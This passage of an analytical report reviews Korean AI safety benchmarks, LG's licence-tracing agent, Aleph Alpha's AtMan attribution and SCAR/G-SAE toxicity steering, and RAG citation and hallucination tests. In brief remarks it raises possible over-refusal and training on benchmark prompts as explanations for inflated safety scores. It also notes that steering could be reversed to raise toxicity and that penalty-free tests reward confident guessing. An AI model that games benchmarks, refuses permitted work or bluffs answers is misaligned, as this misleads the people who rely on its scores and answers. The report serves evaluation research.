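where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer contains the harmful content it describes. Suppose a task has criteria with weights 1, 2, 3 and 3. An answer that names a dangerous chemical (weight 1) and explains how to obtain it (weight 2), but not how to use it as a weapon, has a risk of 3/9, or 33%.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues included K-EXAONE and HyperCLOVA X among the models they evaluated. LG later published its own ROK-FORTRESS scores for two generations of its model. Higher scores mean safer answers. The table comes from LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, the newer model's download page.

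| Model | KGC-Safety (LG's own) | ROK-FORTRESS (outside) |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | 89.5 |
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 92.0 | 86.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | 47.6 |

ROK-FORTRESS consists entirely of adversarial attacks, most of them about graver harms, so a lower score on it doesn't by itself discredit LG's benchmark. The comparison with Qwen3.5 is more revealing, because the first K-EXAONE beat it by 4 points on LG's test but trailed it by 25 on ROK-FORTRESS. A government office that chose K-EXAONE in January for its 96.1% score would have misjudged how the model would handle a determined attacker.

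K-EXAONE 2.0, which LG released on 31 July 2026, improved by 28.6 points on ROK-FORTRESS and leads on both tests. LG deserves credit for publishing the older model's poor result. The gain may be real progress, but part of ROK-FORTRESS, an outside benchmark, was public before the release, so training on similar prompts could also have raised the score. Neither the model page nor the announcement gives a refusal rate for the benchmark's harmless prompts, so over-refusal may also explain some of the gain.

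In that announcement, LG AI Research averaged the two benchmarks, giving 94.6 for its model and 89.0 for Qwen3.5, a lead of 5.6 points. On the outside benchmark alone, the lead is 3.4 points.

Two other Korean projects tested older LG models. *AssurAI* (2025) covers 35 kinds of risk and gave EXAONE 3.5 an average of 3.90 on a scale where 5 is safest. Most category averages fell between 3.3 and 4.0. In *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), the telecoms company KT compared its own model with EXAONE 3.5 on a test KT had written, and KT's model came first, as K-EXAONE did on LG's test. On harmful content, KT's model scored 97.75%, and the 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE scored 87.87%.

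Shared tests would make such results easier to compare. Naver released SQuARe and KoSBI publicly, with English translations of the annotations, but LG used neither in its January report. KT adapted the English over-refusal test XSTest for its own Korean dataset. ROK-FORTRESS has the clearest record of outside use among these Korean benchmarks, because LG adopted it for K-EXAONE 2.0.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

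American safety data also carry national norms, so a Korean company that imports them is still choosing whose norms to apply. This is a good argument for building Korean data, but it doesn't settle which Koreans should decide. In SQuARe, a majority of three crowd workers decided whether an answer was acceptable, using categories the team had developed with specialists in law and social science. KoSBI used human rights law to choose its groups. LG took its criteria for Korean sensitivity from the constitution, domestic statutes and "verified historical consensus".

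These methods can lead to opposite answers. SQuARe avoids taking a side on divisive questions. Under LG's criteria, the right answer on a sensitive historical subject follows Korean law and the accepted record. On questions about defectors, LG's rule protects a minority from a common falsehood. The rule is harder to defend for a territorial dispute, because K-EXAONE also works in Japanese, and a user in Osaka who asks about the islets that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima would reasonably want to hear both governments' claims.

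The National Security Act raises a more serious problem. The Act punishes praise for North Korea, and UN human rights bodies have criticised it for restricting free speech. LG judges one domain by UN standards and another by this Act, so the two can conflict. If a student asked for North Korea's best argument for its own system, a useful answer might break a criterion based on the Act, and an answer that breaks even one criterion fails.

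The government's role makes this a practical concern. LG built K-EXAONE with computing resources from a state programme for sovereign AI and used data from public agencies. According to LG AI Research, the interior ministry has chosen another of its models, EXAONE 4.5, to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day. The state supports LG, buys its models and makes some of the laws that define a safe answer. There is no evidence that officials chose LG's criteria, but a company in this position has little reason to leave out a law that the government enforces.

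Lee, Park and colleagues at Naver acknowledge that some of the sensitive issues in their dataset are specific to Korea, and they encourage researchers elsewhere to build datasets for their own societies. They also published the annotators' individual votes because they regard disagreement as information about how people differ. In the *K-EXAONE Technical Report*, LG says that authoritative sources make its criteria objective and that other countries could replace the Korean part with their own.

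LG's approach addresses differences between countries but not disagreements among Koreans, who may dispute even an authoritative law or official history. Naver's published votes are more useful here, because a developer could train a model to present several views where annotators were split. LG could publish all 1,130 of its criteria, five for each risk area, so that Korean historians and civil liberties lawyers could challenge specific ones.

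### Tracing a dataset's licences

LG has also worked on the legal side of training data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* had documented the problem of unreliable licences, and LG's *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can judge a dataset's legal risk from its licence alone. Tracing every source by hand is slow, so LG built an AI agent, AutoCompliance, to do it.

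Suppose an insurer wants to train a chatbot on 100,000 Korean dialogues that carry the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. The agent would look for the sources of the dialogues, collect the terms of each, and then assess the whole. It might find the following:

| Source | Dialogues | Terms | Can the insurer rely on the MIT licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the uploader's staff | 60,000 | MIT | Yes |
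| Translated from a university's English dataset | 30,000 | Non-commercial use only | No |
| Copied from a web forum | 10,000 | Forum forbids copying for AI training | No |

The uploader could grant only the rights it had, so the MIT label is reliable for 60% of the data. The agent would also have to trace the university's dataset. If a commercial model wrote some of the answers in it, that model's terms might forbid using them to train a competitor. The insurer could drop the 40,000 doubtful dialogues, ask for permission, or keep the data for research. A lawyer would still have to decide whether the restrictions bind the insurer, since that depends on the country and on how the uploader used the material.

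In LG's account of the agent, Sohn (2025) reports that it reviewed a dataset in 53.1 seconds on average, at a cost of $0.29, while a human reviewer needed over 2,400 seconds. At those rates, 1,000 datasets would take the agent about 15 hours and a person about 670. LG publishes the results in a database called NEXUS, which assigns each dataset an overall class of legal risk based on 18 criteria. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS* describes the agent as generally more precise than human reviewers but adds that lawyers check its findings and that the company can't guarantee their accuracy. The lawyers' checks matter because the agent could wrongly clear a dataset if it missed a single source.

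Later studies support LG's main point. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models on Hugging Face included the full licence text and required notices, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) tracks licences from datasets to models to applications. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but every type that imposes obligations survived less than 7% of the time. AI-specific licences, some of which forbid uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application.

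Developers use those special licences to prohibit harm. LG's licence for the first K-EXAONE banned misinformation, discrimination and other harmful uses, and anyone who passed the model on had to include the same terms. LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under Apache 2.0, which has no such bans. If restrictions disappear as often as *Don't Trust the Label* suggests, LG gave up little practical protection, but it lost a legal basis for acting against an abusive user it could identify.

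## What did Aleph Alpha's explainability research show?

German authorities generally have to give reasons for their decisions. If an official uses a language model to check a housing benefit application and gets the answer that the applicant earns too much, the official needs to know which figure in which document led to that answer. Aleph Alpha's customers include Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. In a statement printed in StartupCafe's *Un laborator AI canadian cumpără un startup german*, co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer promised such customers transparency and compliance with regulations. The small company probably invested in explainability mainly to meet these customers' needs, though nobody there seems to have said so outright.

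### How AtMan works

*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb et al., 2023), short for "attention manipulation", introduced a way to identify which parts of an input led a model to its output. Its three lead authors all worked at Aleph Alpha, including the company's co-founder Samuel Weinbach. The other authors came from TU Darmstadt and German research centres.

When a language model predicts the next token, it gives each earlier token an attention score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weights determine how much the model draws on each token. AtMan shrinks the scores of one token in every layer of the model, then checks how much worse the model becomes at predicting the original output. For token $i$,

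$$\tilde{H}_{i} = (1-f)\,H_{i}, \qquad E_i = L(\theta_{-i}) - L(\theta)$$

Here $H_i$ is the attention scores of token $i$, and $f$ is the suppression factor, which the team set to 0.9. $L(\theta)$ is the normal model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the output, and $L(\theta_{-i})$ is the loss with token $i$ suppressed. The difference $E_i$ is the token's relevance.

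In the paper's example, the input is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the output is "fries". With nothing suppressed, the model has a loss of 1.72, so it gives "fries" a probability of about 18%. AtMan suppresses each input word in turn, restoring it before suppressing the next. "Burgers" gets the highest score, 14.2, so AtMan's explanation is that the model wrote "fries" mainly because of "burgers". If 14.2 is the loss with "burgers" suppressed, the word's relevance is 14.2 − 1.72, or about 12.5, and the probability of "fries" has fallen to less than one in a million.

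Suppression weakens a token without deleting it. Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. Multiplying the first score by 0.1 lowers that token's weight to 27%. But attention scores can be negative. If the first score were −2, multiplying it by 0.1 would give −0.2 and increase the token's weight from 3.5% to 18%. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried adding a negative number to the score, which always lowers the weight. This worked slightly better for single tokens but slightly worse for groups of similar ones, so they kept multiplication.

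### Memory, time and repeated information

Most earlier methods for explaining these models use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part of the input. To calculate them, a computer has to store the intermediate results from every layer and then work backwards through the model. This roughly doubles the memory required, so a company would have to keep about half of an expensive processor's memory free in case a customer asked for an explanation. AtMan only runs the model forwards and can discard the intermediate results as it goes. On a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, it needed little more memory than an ordinary run of the model. A leading gradient method by Hila Chefer and colleagues ran out of memory on a model with 34 billion parameters.

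AtMan is slower, however, because it runs the model once for every token it suppresses. Explaining an image of 144 tokens took between one and three seconds of computing time, about ten times as long as Chefer's method. Spreading the runs over several processors or suppressing whole phrases at once makes it faster. The team tested phrase suppression on an employment contract of around 500 tokens, split into about 50 pieces. When they asked about the hourly pay, AtMan highlighted the clause that sets it at $10. When they asked how many wheels a bike has, which the contract doesn't mention, it did not highlight an irrelevant clause.

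Repeated information causes a different problem. If a letter states an applicant's income twice, suppressing either mention alone barely changes the answer because the model can still read the other, so both mentions look irrelevant. This happens constantly with images, because models divide them into small patches, and hiding one patch of a panda leaves most of the panda visible.

AtMan therefore suppresses similar tokens together. It measures the cosine similarity $s$, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the lists of numbers that represent the chosen token and another token. If the similarity is at least 0.7, it multiplies the other token's attention scores by $1 - 0.9s$. The chosen patch has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its multiplier is 0.1. A patch with a similarity of 0.8 has a multiplier of 0.28, and a patch with a similarity of 0.6 is unchanged. Without this step, AtMan often highlighted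 a patch at the edge of the picture instead of the object. The similarity comes from the model's first layer, before the model has related the tokens to their context. AtMan could therefore still miss an income that the letter states once in figures and once in words.

### Results on text and images

For text, the team used SQuAD, a set of more than 107,000 questions about short paragraphs in which people have marked the answers. They asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to answer each question and checked whether AtMan highlighted the marked words. For images, they used 27,871 photographs in which people had outlined an object, and a model called MAGMA that describes pictures. They scored each explanation with

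$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i/x_{\max})\, y_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the relevance of token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if people marked that token and 0 if they did not. Precision is the share of all the relevance that falls on the marked part. Recall is the average relevance of the marked part, relative to the highest value anywhere.

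The table shows the average results as percentages. The last row is the score an explanation would get if it gave every token the same relevance, calculated from the average size of the marked areas.

| Method | Text, precision | Images, precision | Images, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 | 15.7 |
| Chefer's method | 72.7 | 58.3 | 11.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 | 10.7 |
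| Input times gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 | 10.8 |
| Attention rollout | 23.1 | 43.6 | 1.3 |
| Same relevance everywhere | about 2 | about 56 | 100 |

AtMan's text result is strong, since the answer makes up only about 2% of a typical paragraph. But Chefer's method does about as well, scoring one point lower on precision and slightly higher on recall, so AtMan's advantage for text is its low memory use.

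The image result is weaker than it looks. The marked object fills 56% of the average picture, so an explanation that highlighted the whole picture would score about 56% for precision. AtMan scores less than ten points above that baseline, and Chefer's method scores barely above it. AtMan may also have had a small advantage, because the team chose AtMan's settings using a sample of the same photographs and did not tune the other methods.

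AtMan kept most of its lead over Chefer's method on BLIP, an image model with a different design, where its precision was 64.6% compared with 59.7%. It did less well in a preliminary test on 10,000 harder questions about pictures. Its precision there was 52.4%, well above the 33.3% for integrated gradients, but its recall was slightly lower. Deiseroth and colleagues also found that joint explanations of a picture and a question worked best when the answer was more than yes or no. If the same is true of documents, it would be a drawback for public authorities, which have to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

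### Plausible or faithful?

These benchmarks measure whether an explanation matches human judgment. Researchers call this plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects what the model did. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), for instance, tests the two separately. Suppose a model is given a paragraph saying that Paris is the capital of France, but answers a question about the capital from memory. A faithful explanation would leave that sentence unmarked and would fail on SQuAD, while an explanation that highlighted it would score well but mislead the reader. Deiseroth and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing questions whose answers are obvious from the input, but they could not rule it out.

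As MAGMA grew from 6 to 30 billion parameters, its score on a standard test of questions about images rose from 60.0 to 64.2, but AtMan's precision fell from 65.5% to 63.6%. The researchers suggest that a more capable model may need a more complex explanation, which matches simple human labels less well.

A common test of an explanation's faithfulness removes parts of the input in order of their supposed relevance and tracks the model's output. *MambaLRP* (2024) describes two versions. If the explanation is faithful, removing the most relevant tokens first should quickly degrade the model's answer, while removing the least relevant first should leave it intact until many tokens are gone. Plotting the output as tokens are removed gives a curve for each version, and a larger gap between the curves indicates a more faithful explanation. The AtMan paper does not include this test.

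Deiseroth and colleagues argue that AtMan is faithful because it shows which inputs change the model's output, even when the result surprises people. This is a good argument for large relevance scores, which mean that suppressing the token changed the prediction. Reading off attention weights doesn't test the model in this way, and *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) had already questioned the faithfulness of explanations based on attention. A low score is harder to interpret. The token may be irrelevant, the model may have found the same information elsewhere, or the multiplication may have failed to suppress the token.

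Later research has favoured layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides up the model's output score and passes the shares back through the layers to the input. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, adapted it to the attention mechanism and claim that their version is more faithful than existing methods. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to study why models fail. In 60 randomly chosen failures, changing the tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest always fixed the mistake, whereas a simple gradient method sometimes missed the right tokens. The comparison did not include AtMan.

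Relevance propagation can give different explanations for two networks that calculate the same thing. If a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4, one version of the method gives the 2 either half or a quarter of the credit, depending on which two numbers the network multiplies first. No method can yet guarantee an official an accurate account of why a model gave an answer. A citation to a payslip, or even a perfectly faithful relevance map, would show only that the payslip mattered, not whether the model applied the income limit correctly.

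### Detecting and steering toxicity

Aleph Alpha and TU Darmstadt also run a joint laboratory, Lab1141, whose researchers looked for concepts inside a model. *SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presented a small added network that detects a concept such as toxicity before the model writes anything, and can strengthen or weaken that concept. Most of the paper's authors were at the university, and only Björn Deiseroth, who had also led the AtMan work, listed Aleph Alpha as an affiliation.

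SCAR builds on the sparse autoencoder. At each token, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, $x$, that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder converts $x$ into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active, and learns to reconstruct $x$ from that list. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will correspond to one concept. But an ordinary sparse autoencoder learns without labels, so it may never form a feature for toxicity, or may spread toxicity over hundreds of features. SCAR reserves one feature for a chosen concept and trains it on labelled examples.

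Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, developed the idea into the guided sparse autoencoder, or G-SAE. For a single concept, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \hat{x}-x \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} - \big[\,y\log f_0 + (1-y)\log(1-f_0)\,\big]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $f_0$ is the reserved feature, between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 for toxic text and 0 for other text. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. For a toxic sentence, the second term is about 0.11 if the feature is 0.9 but 1.61 if it is 0.2, so training pushes the feature upwards.

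To steer the model, the researchers take the direction $d$ that the autoencoder has learned for toxicity and add it to the model's internal state:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}\,d$$

The researchers used $\alpha = -0.4$ for toxicity, which moves the state away from toxicity by 40% of the state's length. A positive $\alpha$ would make the text more toxic, and they acknowledge that people could misuse the method this way. The steering doesn't change the language model's parameters, so an operator could switch it on or off.

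The 2024 paper promises "full steerability" without loss of quality, but its measured effect is more modest. On Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, SCAR reduced toxicity by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for highly toxic prompts. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. The figures for G-SAE are much higher:

| Model | Fall in toxicity | Fall in grammar and spelling score |
|---|---|---|
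| Llama 3 8B | 91.2% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to follow instructions | 86.5% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 92.9% | 0.8% |

Three of these models showed a large reduction with almost no loss in grammar. The 12% loss in the largest model is more worrying, because businesses are more likely to use a model of that size for demanding work.

Härle and colleagues also compared G-SAE with other ways of steering, using a score that averages freedom from toxicity and quality of language. The unsteered model scored 0.89, an ordinary sparse autoencoder 0.95, and G-SAE 0.98. Two simpler methods that derive a direction from labelled examples without an autoencoder both scored 0.97. The ordinary autoencoder's lower score than these two methods is consistent with *AxBench* (2025), which tested 500 concepts and found that simple baselines steer models better than sparse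 autoencoders do. Labels close that gap, but on this measure G-SAE is only slightly ahead of the simpler methods, which also use labels. In direct comparisons, however, a language model acting as judge chose G-SAE's answers more often.

G-SAE can also detect the concept it steers, and the researchers devised a score for how well a single feature captures it:

$$\text{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{2(a_0-a_1) + g}{2}$$

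Here $a_0$ is the accuracy of the best single feature at recognising the concept, $a_1$ is the accuracy of the next best once that one is removed, and $g$ measures how little other features add. A perfect feature scores 1. For toxicity, G-SAE's best feature was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The next best was right 71% of the time, and $g$ was 0.80. This gives a score of $0.78 \times (0.14+0.80)/2$, or 0.37, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The model evidently represents toxicity in more than one way. In the paper's examples, the reserved feature responded to whole toxic sentences, while another responded only to swear words. Personal data such as telephone numbers and names were easier to isolate, with an average score of 0.62.

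An accuracy of 78% is too low for a moderation classifier that works alone. The method also needs labelled examples of every concept, which would be expensive for a long list of harms. Above all, toxic language and harmful help are separate problems, as the first Aya model's results showed. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper tests whether steering would stop a model from politely explaining how to poison someone, or whether it would work when a user is trying to get around it.

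### From research to product

AtMan did reach Aleph Alpha's product, the PhariaAI platform, where the documentation page *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* presents it as a way to change what a model writes. In one example, given a prompt in which Lucas likes soccer and basketball, the model continues that he will play soccer today. When the user suppresses "soccer", the model writes that he plays basketball with his friends. Aleph Alpha recommends this for designing prompts and leaves the technical details to the paper. Steering uses the same operation as explaining, but it doesn't show the customer why the model gave its original answer.

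There is less evidence that SCAR or G-SAE reached customers. The published tests used models from Meta and Google, not Aleph Alpha's Pharia models, so the two methods' effect on the text a German ministry would receive is unknown.

Aleph Alpha's retreat from frontier models also made these methods harder to apply. PhariaAI, its main product since September 2024, can run models from other developers, as The Decoder reports. AtMan has to alter a model's attention scores, and G-SAE has to read and change a model's internal state. Both work with an open-weight model but not with a closed one that runs on another company's servers. Aleph Alpha could still use the methods on its own specialised models. The latest of these is Kolibri, presented in early October 2026, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

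Weinbach's appointment as chief research officer of the merged company is the best reason to expect explainability research to continue. He helped invent AtMan, and he will have influence over Cohere's much larger models and budget. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has also said he wants to keep Aleph Alpha's talented staff in Germany and expand there, the German news agency dpa reported in *Cohere-Chef*, but his promise doesn't cover what they will study. Much of the work on SCAR and G-SAE took place at TU Darmstadt with public money, and it could continue there even if Cohere lost interest. Without a company that builds models, however, the university would find it harder to get the methods to the officials who need them.

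## Is reducing hallucination a form of safety research, and does it work?

Cohere, AI21 Labs and Mistral have tried to make answers checkable with a simpler method than Aleph Alpha's. They give the model documents along with the question and have it name the ones that support its answer. This is called grounded generation, and its usual form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model. All three companies have sold RAG to businesses, which is one reason people disagree about whether it counts as safety work.

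### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's chatbot how long she has to appeal a rejected claim. Under the insurer's 2026 policy, she has 60 days from the date on the rejection letter. The insurer's files also contain the letter, a brochure about claims, and the 2023 policy, which allowed 90 days.

The software first searches the files, which it has already split into short passages. It compares the question with each passage, either by shared words or by lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fetches perhaps the 20 closest. If the 2026 policy says "request for review" instead of "appeal", a search for shared words may miss it. The later steps can't recover a missed passage, because they work only with the passages the search found.

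A ranking model then sorts the 20 passages by relevance to the question, and the software keeps the top three. The 2023 policy might rank above the current one because it uses the word "appeal". An expired policy is still highly relevant to the question, so ranking by relevance alone does not exclude it.

The language model receives the question and the three passages and writes an answer. Even with the right passage, it may add something from its training data or mix up two sources. For example, it might tell the customer that the 60 days run from the accident instead of from the date on the letter.

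The model attaches citations as it writes, and it may cite the brochure for a deadline that appears only in the policy. Finally, a person or another model checks each statement against the passage it cites. A hurried checker will find "60 days" in both and overlook the wrong starting date. This check also can't catch an expired policy, because an answer of 90 days matches the 2023 text.

Better training of the language model does not improve the first two steps, so Cohere also sells separate models for search and ranking, Embed and Rerank. In August 2026, Mistral announced Agentic Search, which it describes as a layer that helps AI systems find and verify information inside complex documents.

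### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually measure citations with two figures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{all statements}}$$

Suppose the search and ranking worked, and the chatbot gave the customer this answer:

| Statement | Sources cited | Do the sources support it? |
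|---|---|---|
| You have 60 days to appeal. | 2026 policy, rejection letter | Both do |
| The 60 days run from the date on the letter. | 2026 policy, brochure | Only the policy does |
| You must appeal in writing. | Brochure | No, it also allows appeals by phone |
| Most appeals take two weeks. | None | – |

Three of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 60%. Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. If the model had cited all three documents after every sentence, recall would still be 50%, but precision would fall to 3/12, or 25%. If it had left out the last two statements, recall would rise to 100% and precision to 75%, but the customer would not learn how to appeal. So a good test must also measure whether the answer is complete.

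### Cohere's citation training

Cohere trains its Command models to cite sources. Its Command A report describes training examples that start with a user's request and a list of available tools, such as a search engine. Each example then shows the model's reasoning about which tools to use, its searches or other tool calls, and their results, and ends with an answer that cites those results. Several annotators reviewed each human-made example for supervised fine-tuning, and at least three voted on each preference judgement. Cohere also used language models to generate whole examples and other models to check them.

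Cohere gives customers citations for individual phrases. Its documentation page *RAG Citations* shows a sample answer in which emperor penguins are the tallest penguins. The citation records exactly where the words "Emperor penguins" appear in the answer and which document supports them, so an application can highlight the phrase and link it to its source. According to *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, a Cohere download page for Command A+, the model writes the citation markers itself, and developers have to switch them on.

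The model predicts citations of this kind the same way it predicts the rest of the text. It has learned that answers cite sources, but it can get a citation wrong just as it can get a fact wrong. A correct citation shows that a passage supports the statement, but not that the passage led the model to write it. AtMan is designed to test for that influence.

### AI21's papers and Maestro

AI21 helped to establish the simple form of RAG that many companies now use. Older systems changed a model's architecture so that it could take in outside information. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, left the model unchanged and put the documents in front of the text it was continuing. In symbols, they replaced

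$$p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \quad \text{with} \quad p_\theta(x_i \mid d,\, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the next token, $d$ is the retrieved text, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, which are the same in both. They found large improvements in how well models of different sizes predicted text, and further gains when they adapted the ranking step to the task. The method also works for a customer who can reach a model only through another company's servers. All the authors listed AI21 Labs as their affiliation, so this was much more clearly the company's own research than its theoretical paper on alignment.

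A model can predict text well and still get facts wrong. AI21's researchers addressed this problem later that year in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023). Their benchmark, FACTOR, pairs true statements from a collection of documents with false variations. A model does well if it gives the true version a higher probability than the false ones.

Suppose a text reads "The Danube flows into the", and two models both give "Black Sea" a probability of 0.3. The first gives "Adriatic" 0.1 and the second gives it 0.4. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, depends only on the probability of the words that actually follow, so it rates the two models equally here. FACTOR would pass only the first model, because the second gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

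The researchers found that FACTOR ranks models differently from perplexity and better reflects how factual the models' free writing is. Because choosing between two ready-made statements is easier than writing a page without inventing anything, they recommended using FACTOR alongside methods that check the facts in a model's own text. They also suggested training models on false statements as negative examples, but left this to later work. Pairs of true and false statements would suit direct preference optimisation.

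AI21 later moved from research on factuality to a checking product. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the March launch of Maestro, which AI21 promoted as a way to reduce the work of catching errors in a model's output. The user lists requirements, and Maestro produces an answer, scores it on each requirement, and revises it if it falls short, a cycle that AI21's *Walkthrough Guide* calls "Generate → Validate → Fix". On the highest of three budget settings, Maestro makes several attempts at a fix and runs some of the work in parallel.

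How much this helps depends on the checker. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are false, and the checker catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. If the system replaces every rejected answer with a fresh attempt until one passes, the share of false answers that reach the user is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 2.3\%$$

If the checker catches only 20% of false answers, the share is 8.6%, which is hardly better than with no checking. A low catch rate is quite likely if the checker is a language model with the same knowledge gaps as the model that wrote the answer. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent, but a model that has misunderstood a question may make the same mistake every time.

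AI21's Maestro is mainly a tool for making models follow instructions, and it improves accuracy only if the customer writes requirements that test for it. The examples in AI21's *Quick Start* require a function of no more than ten lines and a marketing email of 150 to 200 words, which a checker can verify by counting, without testing whether anything is true. A user could usefully check grounding by requiring every figure to appear in a supplied document. If the requirement were only that the answer contain no false statements, the checker would have nothing to compare it with.

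### Mistral's citation tools

Mistral's published material on grounding appears to be mostly documentation for customers. Its models can call a search tool and cite passages from the results in their answers. Customers can also upload files to a store that Mistral describes in *Document Library (Beta)* as built-in RAG for agents. Mistral writes in *Citations & References* that its models "have been deeply trained to ground on documents", but it doesn't describe the training or give an error rate.

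The page does show how the citations work. The software numbers the sources, the model places the numbers between pieces of text, and the software looks up each number to print the title and web address. The model can't invent a web address, a common kind of hallucination, because it never writes one, but it can still choose the wrong number. The reader also has to guess how much of the preceding text a reference covers, whereas Cohere's citations mark the exact words they cover.

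Mistral's sample question is "Who won the Nobel Prize in 2024?" The search tool returns three texts. One is about the Peace Prize, which went to the Japanese survivors' organisation Nihon Hidankyo, and the others are general passages about climate change and artificial intelligence. An answer that named only Nihon Hidankyo and cited the first text would have perfect citation precision and recall, but it would leave out the winners of the other prizes. Mistral presumably chose the question to keep the code short, but a real search can also return texts that cover only part of the answer.

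### What the companies report

Cohere's report on Command A gives the most detailed results from any of the three companies. A panel of language models compared each answer with a reference answer, and the table shows the percentage the panel judged correct.

| Test | How the model gets its information | Command A | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Documents supplied | 92.1 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
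| DROP | Documents supplied | 91.1 | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| StrategyQA | Model must search | 76.7 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| Bamboogle | Model must search | 76.0 | 76.0 | 70.4 |
| ChatRAGBench | Conversations about documents from ten datasets | 72.9 | 66.6 | 40.3 |

Command A was at least as good as GPT-4o on four of the five tests. All three models did worse when they had to search for themselves. The questions differ between tests, so searching may not explain the whole drop, but a drop is what one would expect if many errors arise before the model starts to write. These scores don't show whether the citations were right, because a model can give the correct answer and cite the wrong document, or guess correctly from memory.

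Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the new model's accuracy at answering business questions from stored files rose by 20% over Command A Reasoning in an internal test judged by a language model. The announcement gives no hallucination rate, although Cohere did very well on that measure in an independent test published the same day.

### Independent tests

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Models summarise documents, and a detection model checks each summary for statements that its source document doesn't support. The leaderboard therefore tests grounding without the search and ranking steps of RAG.

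A copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists hallucination rates of 4.1% for Mistral Large 2, 4.5% for Command A and 4.6% for AI21's Jamba 1.6 Mini. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, scored 4.2%, and Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone, scored 4.4%. Even on a test with 1,000 documents, the margin of error for a 4.5% rate would be about 1.3 points, so these results don't reliably rank the models.

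Surprisingly, such a small model did as well as one of Anthropic's largest. The task may have been too easy to separate them, or the detector may have missed subtler errors. Vectara has since introduced a larger and harder set of documents, citing the need for a test that reflects newer models. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe Vectara's work and conclude that models still frequently add unsupported or contradictory information even when they have the relevant text. At Command A's rate, an insurer producing 1,000 summaries a day would send out about 45 that contained something the source did not support.

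The independent test that flatters Cohere measures something else. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave models 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software, with no documents or tools. They instructed each model to answer only if it was confident. Their main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{N-c}$$

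Here $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, and $N$ is the number of questions. The model answered the remaining $N - c - i$ questions partly correctly or declined to answer them.

Suppose a test adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for no answer. A model that guesses with a probability $q$ of being right gains $q-(1-q) = 2q-1$ points on average, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is more likely than not to be right. An ordinary test has no penalty for errors, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argue that such tests teach models to sound confident when they are unsure. For questions about drug doses, a tester could subtract nine points for a wrong answer, so that guessing would raise the expected score only if the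 model had more than a 90% chance of being right.

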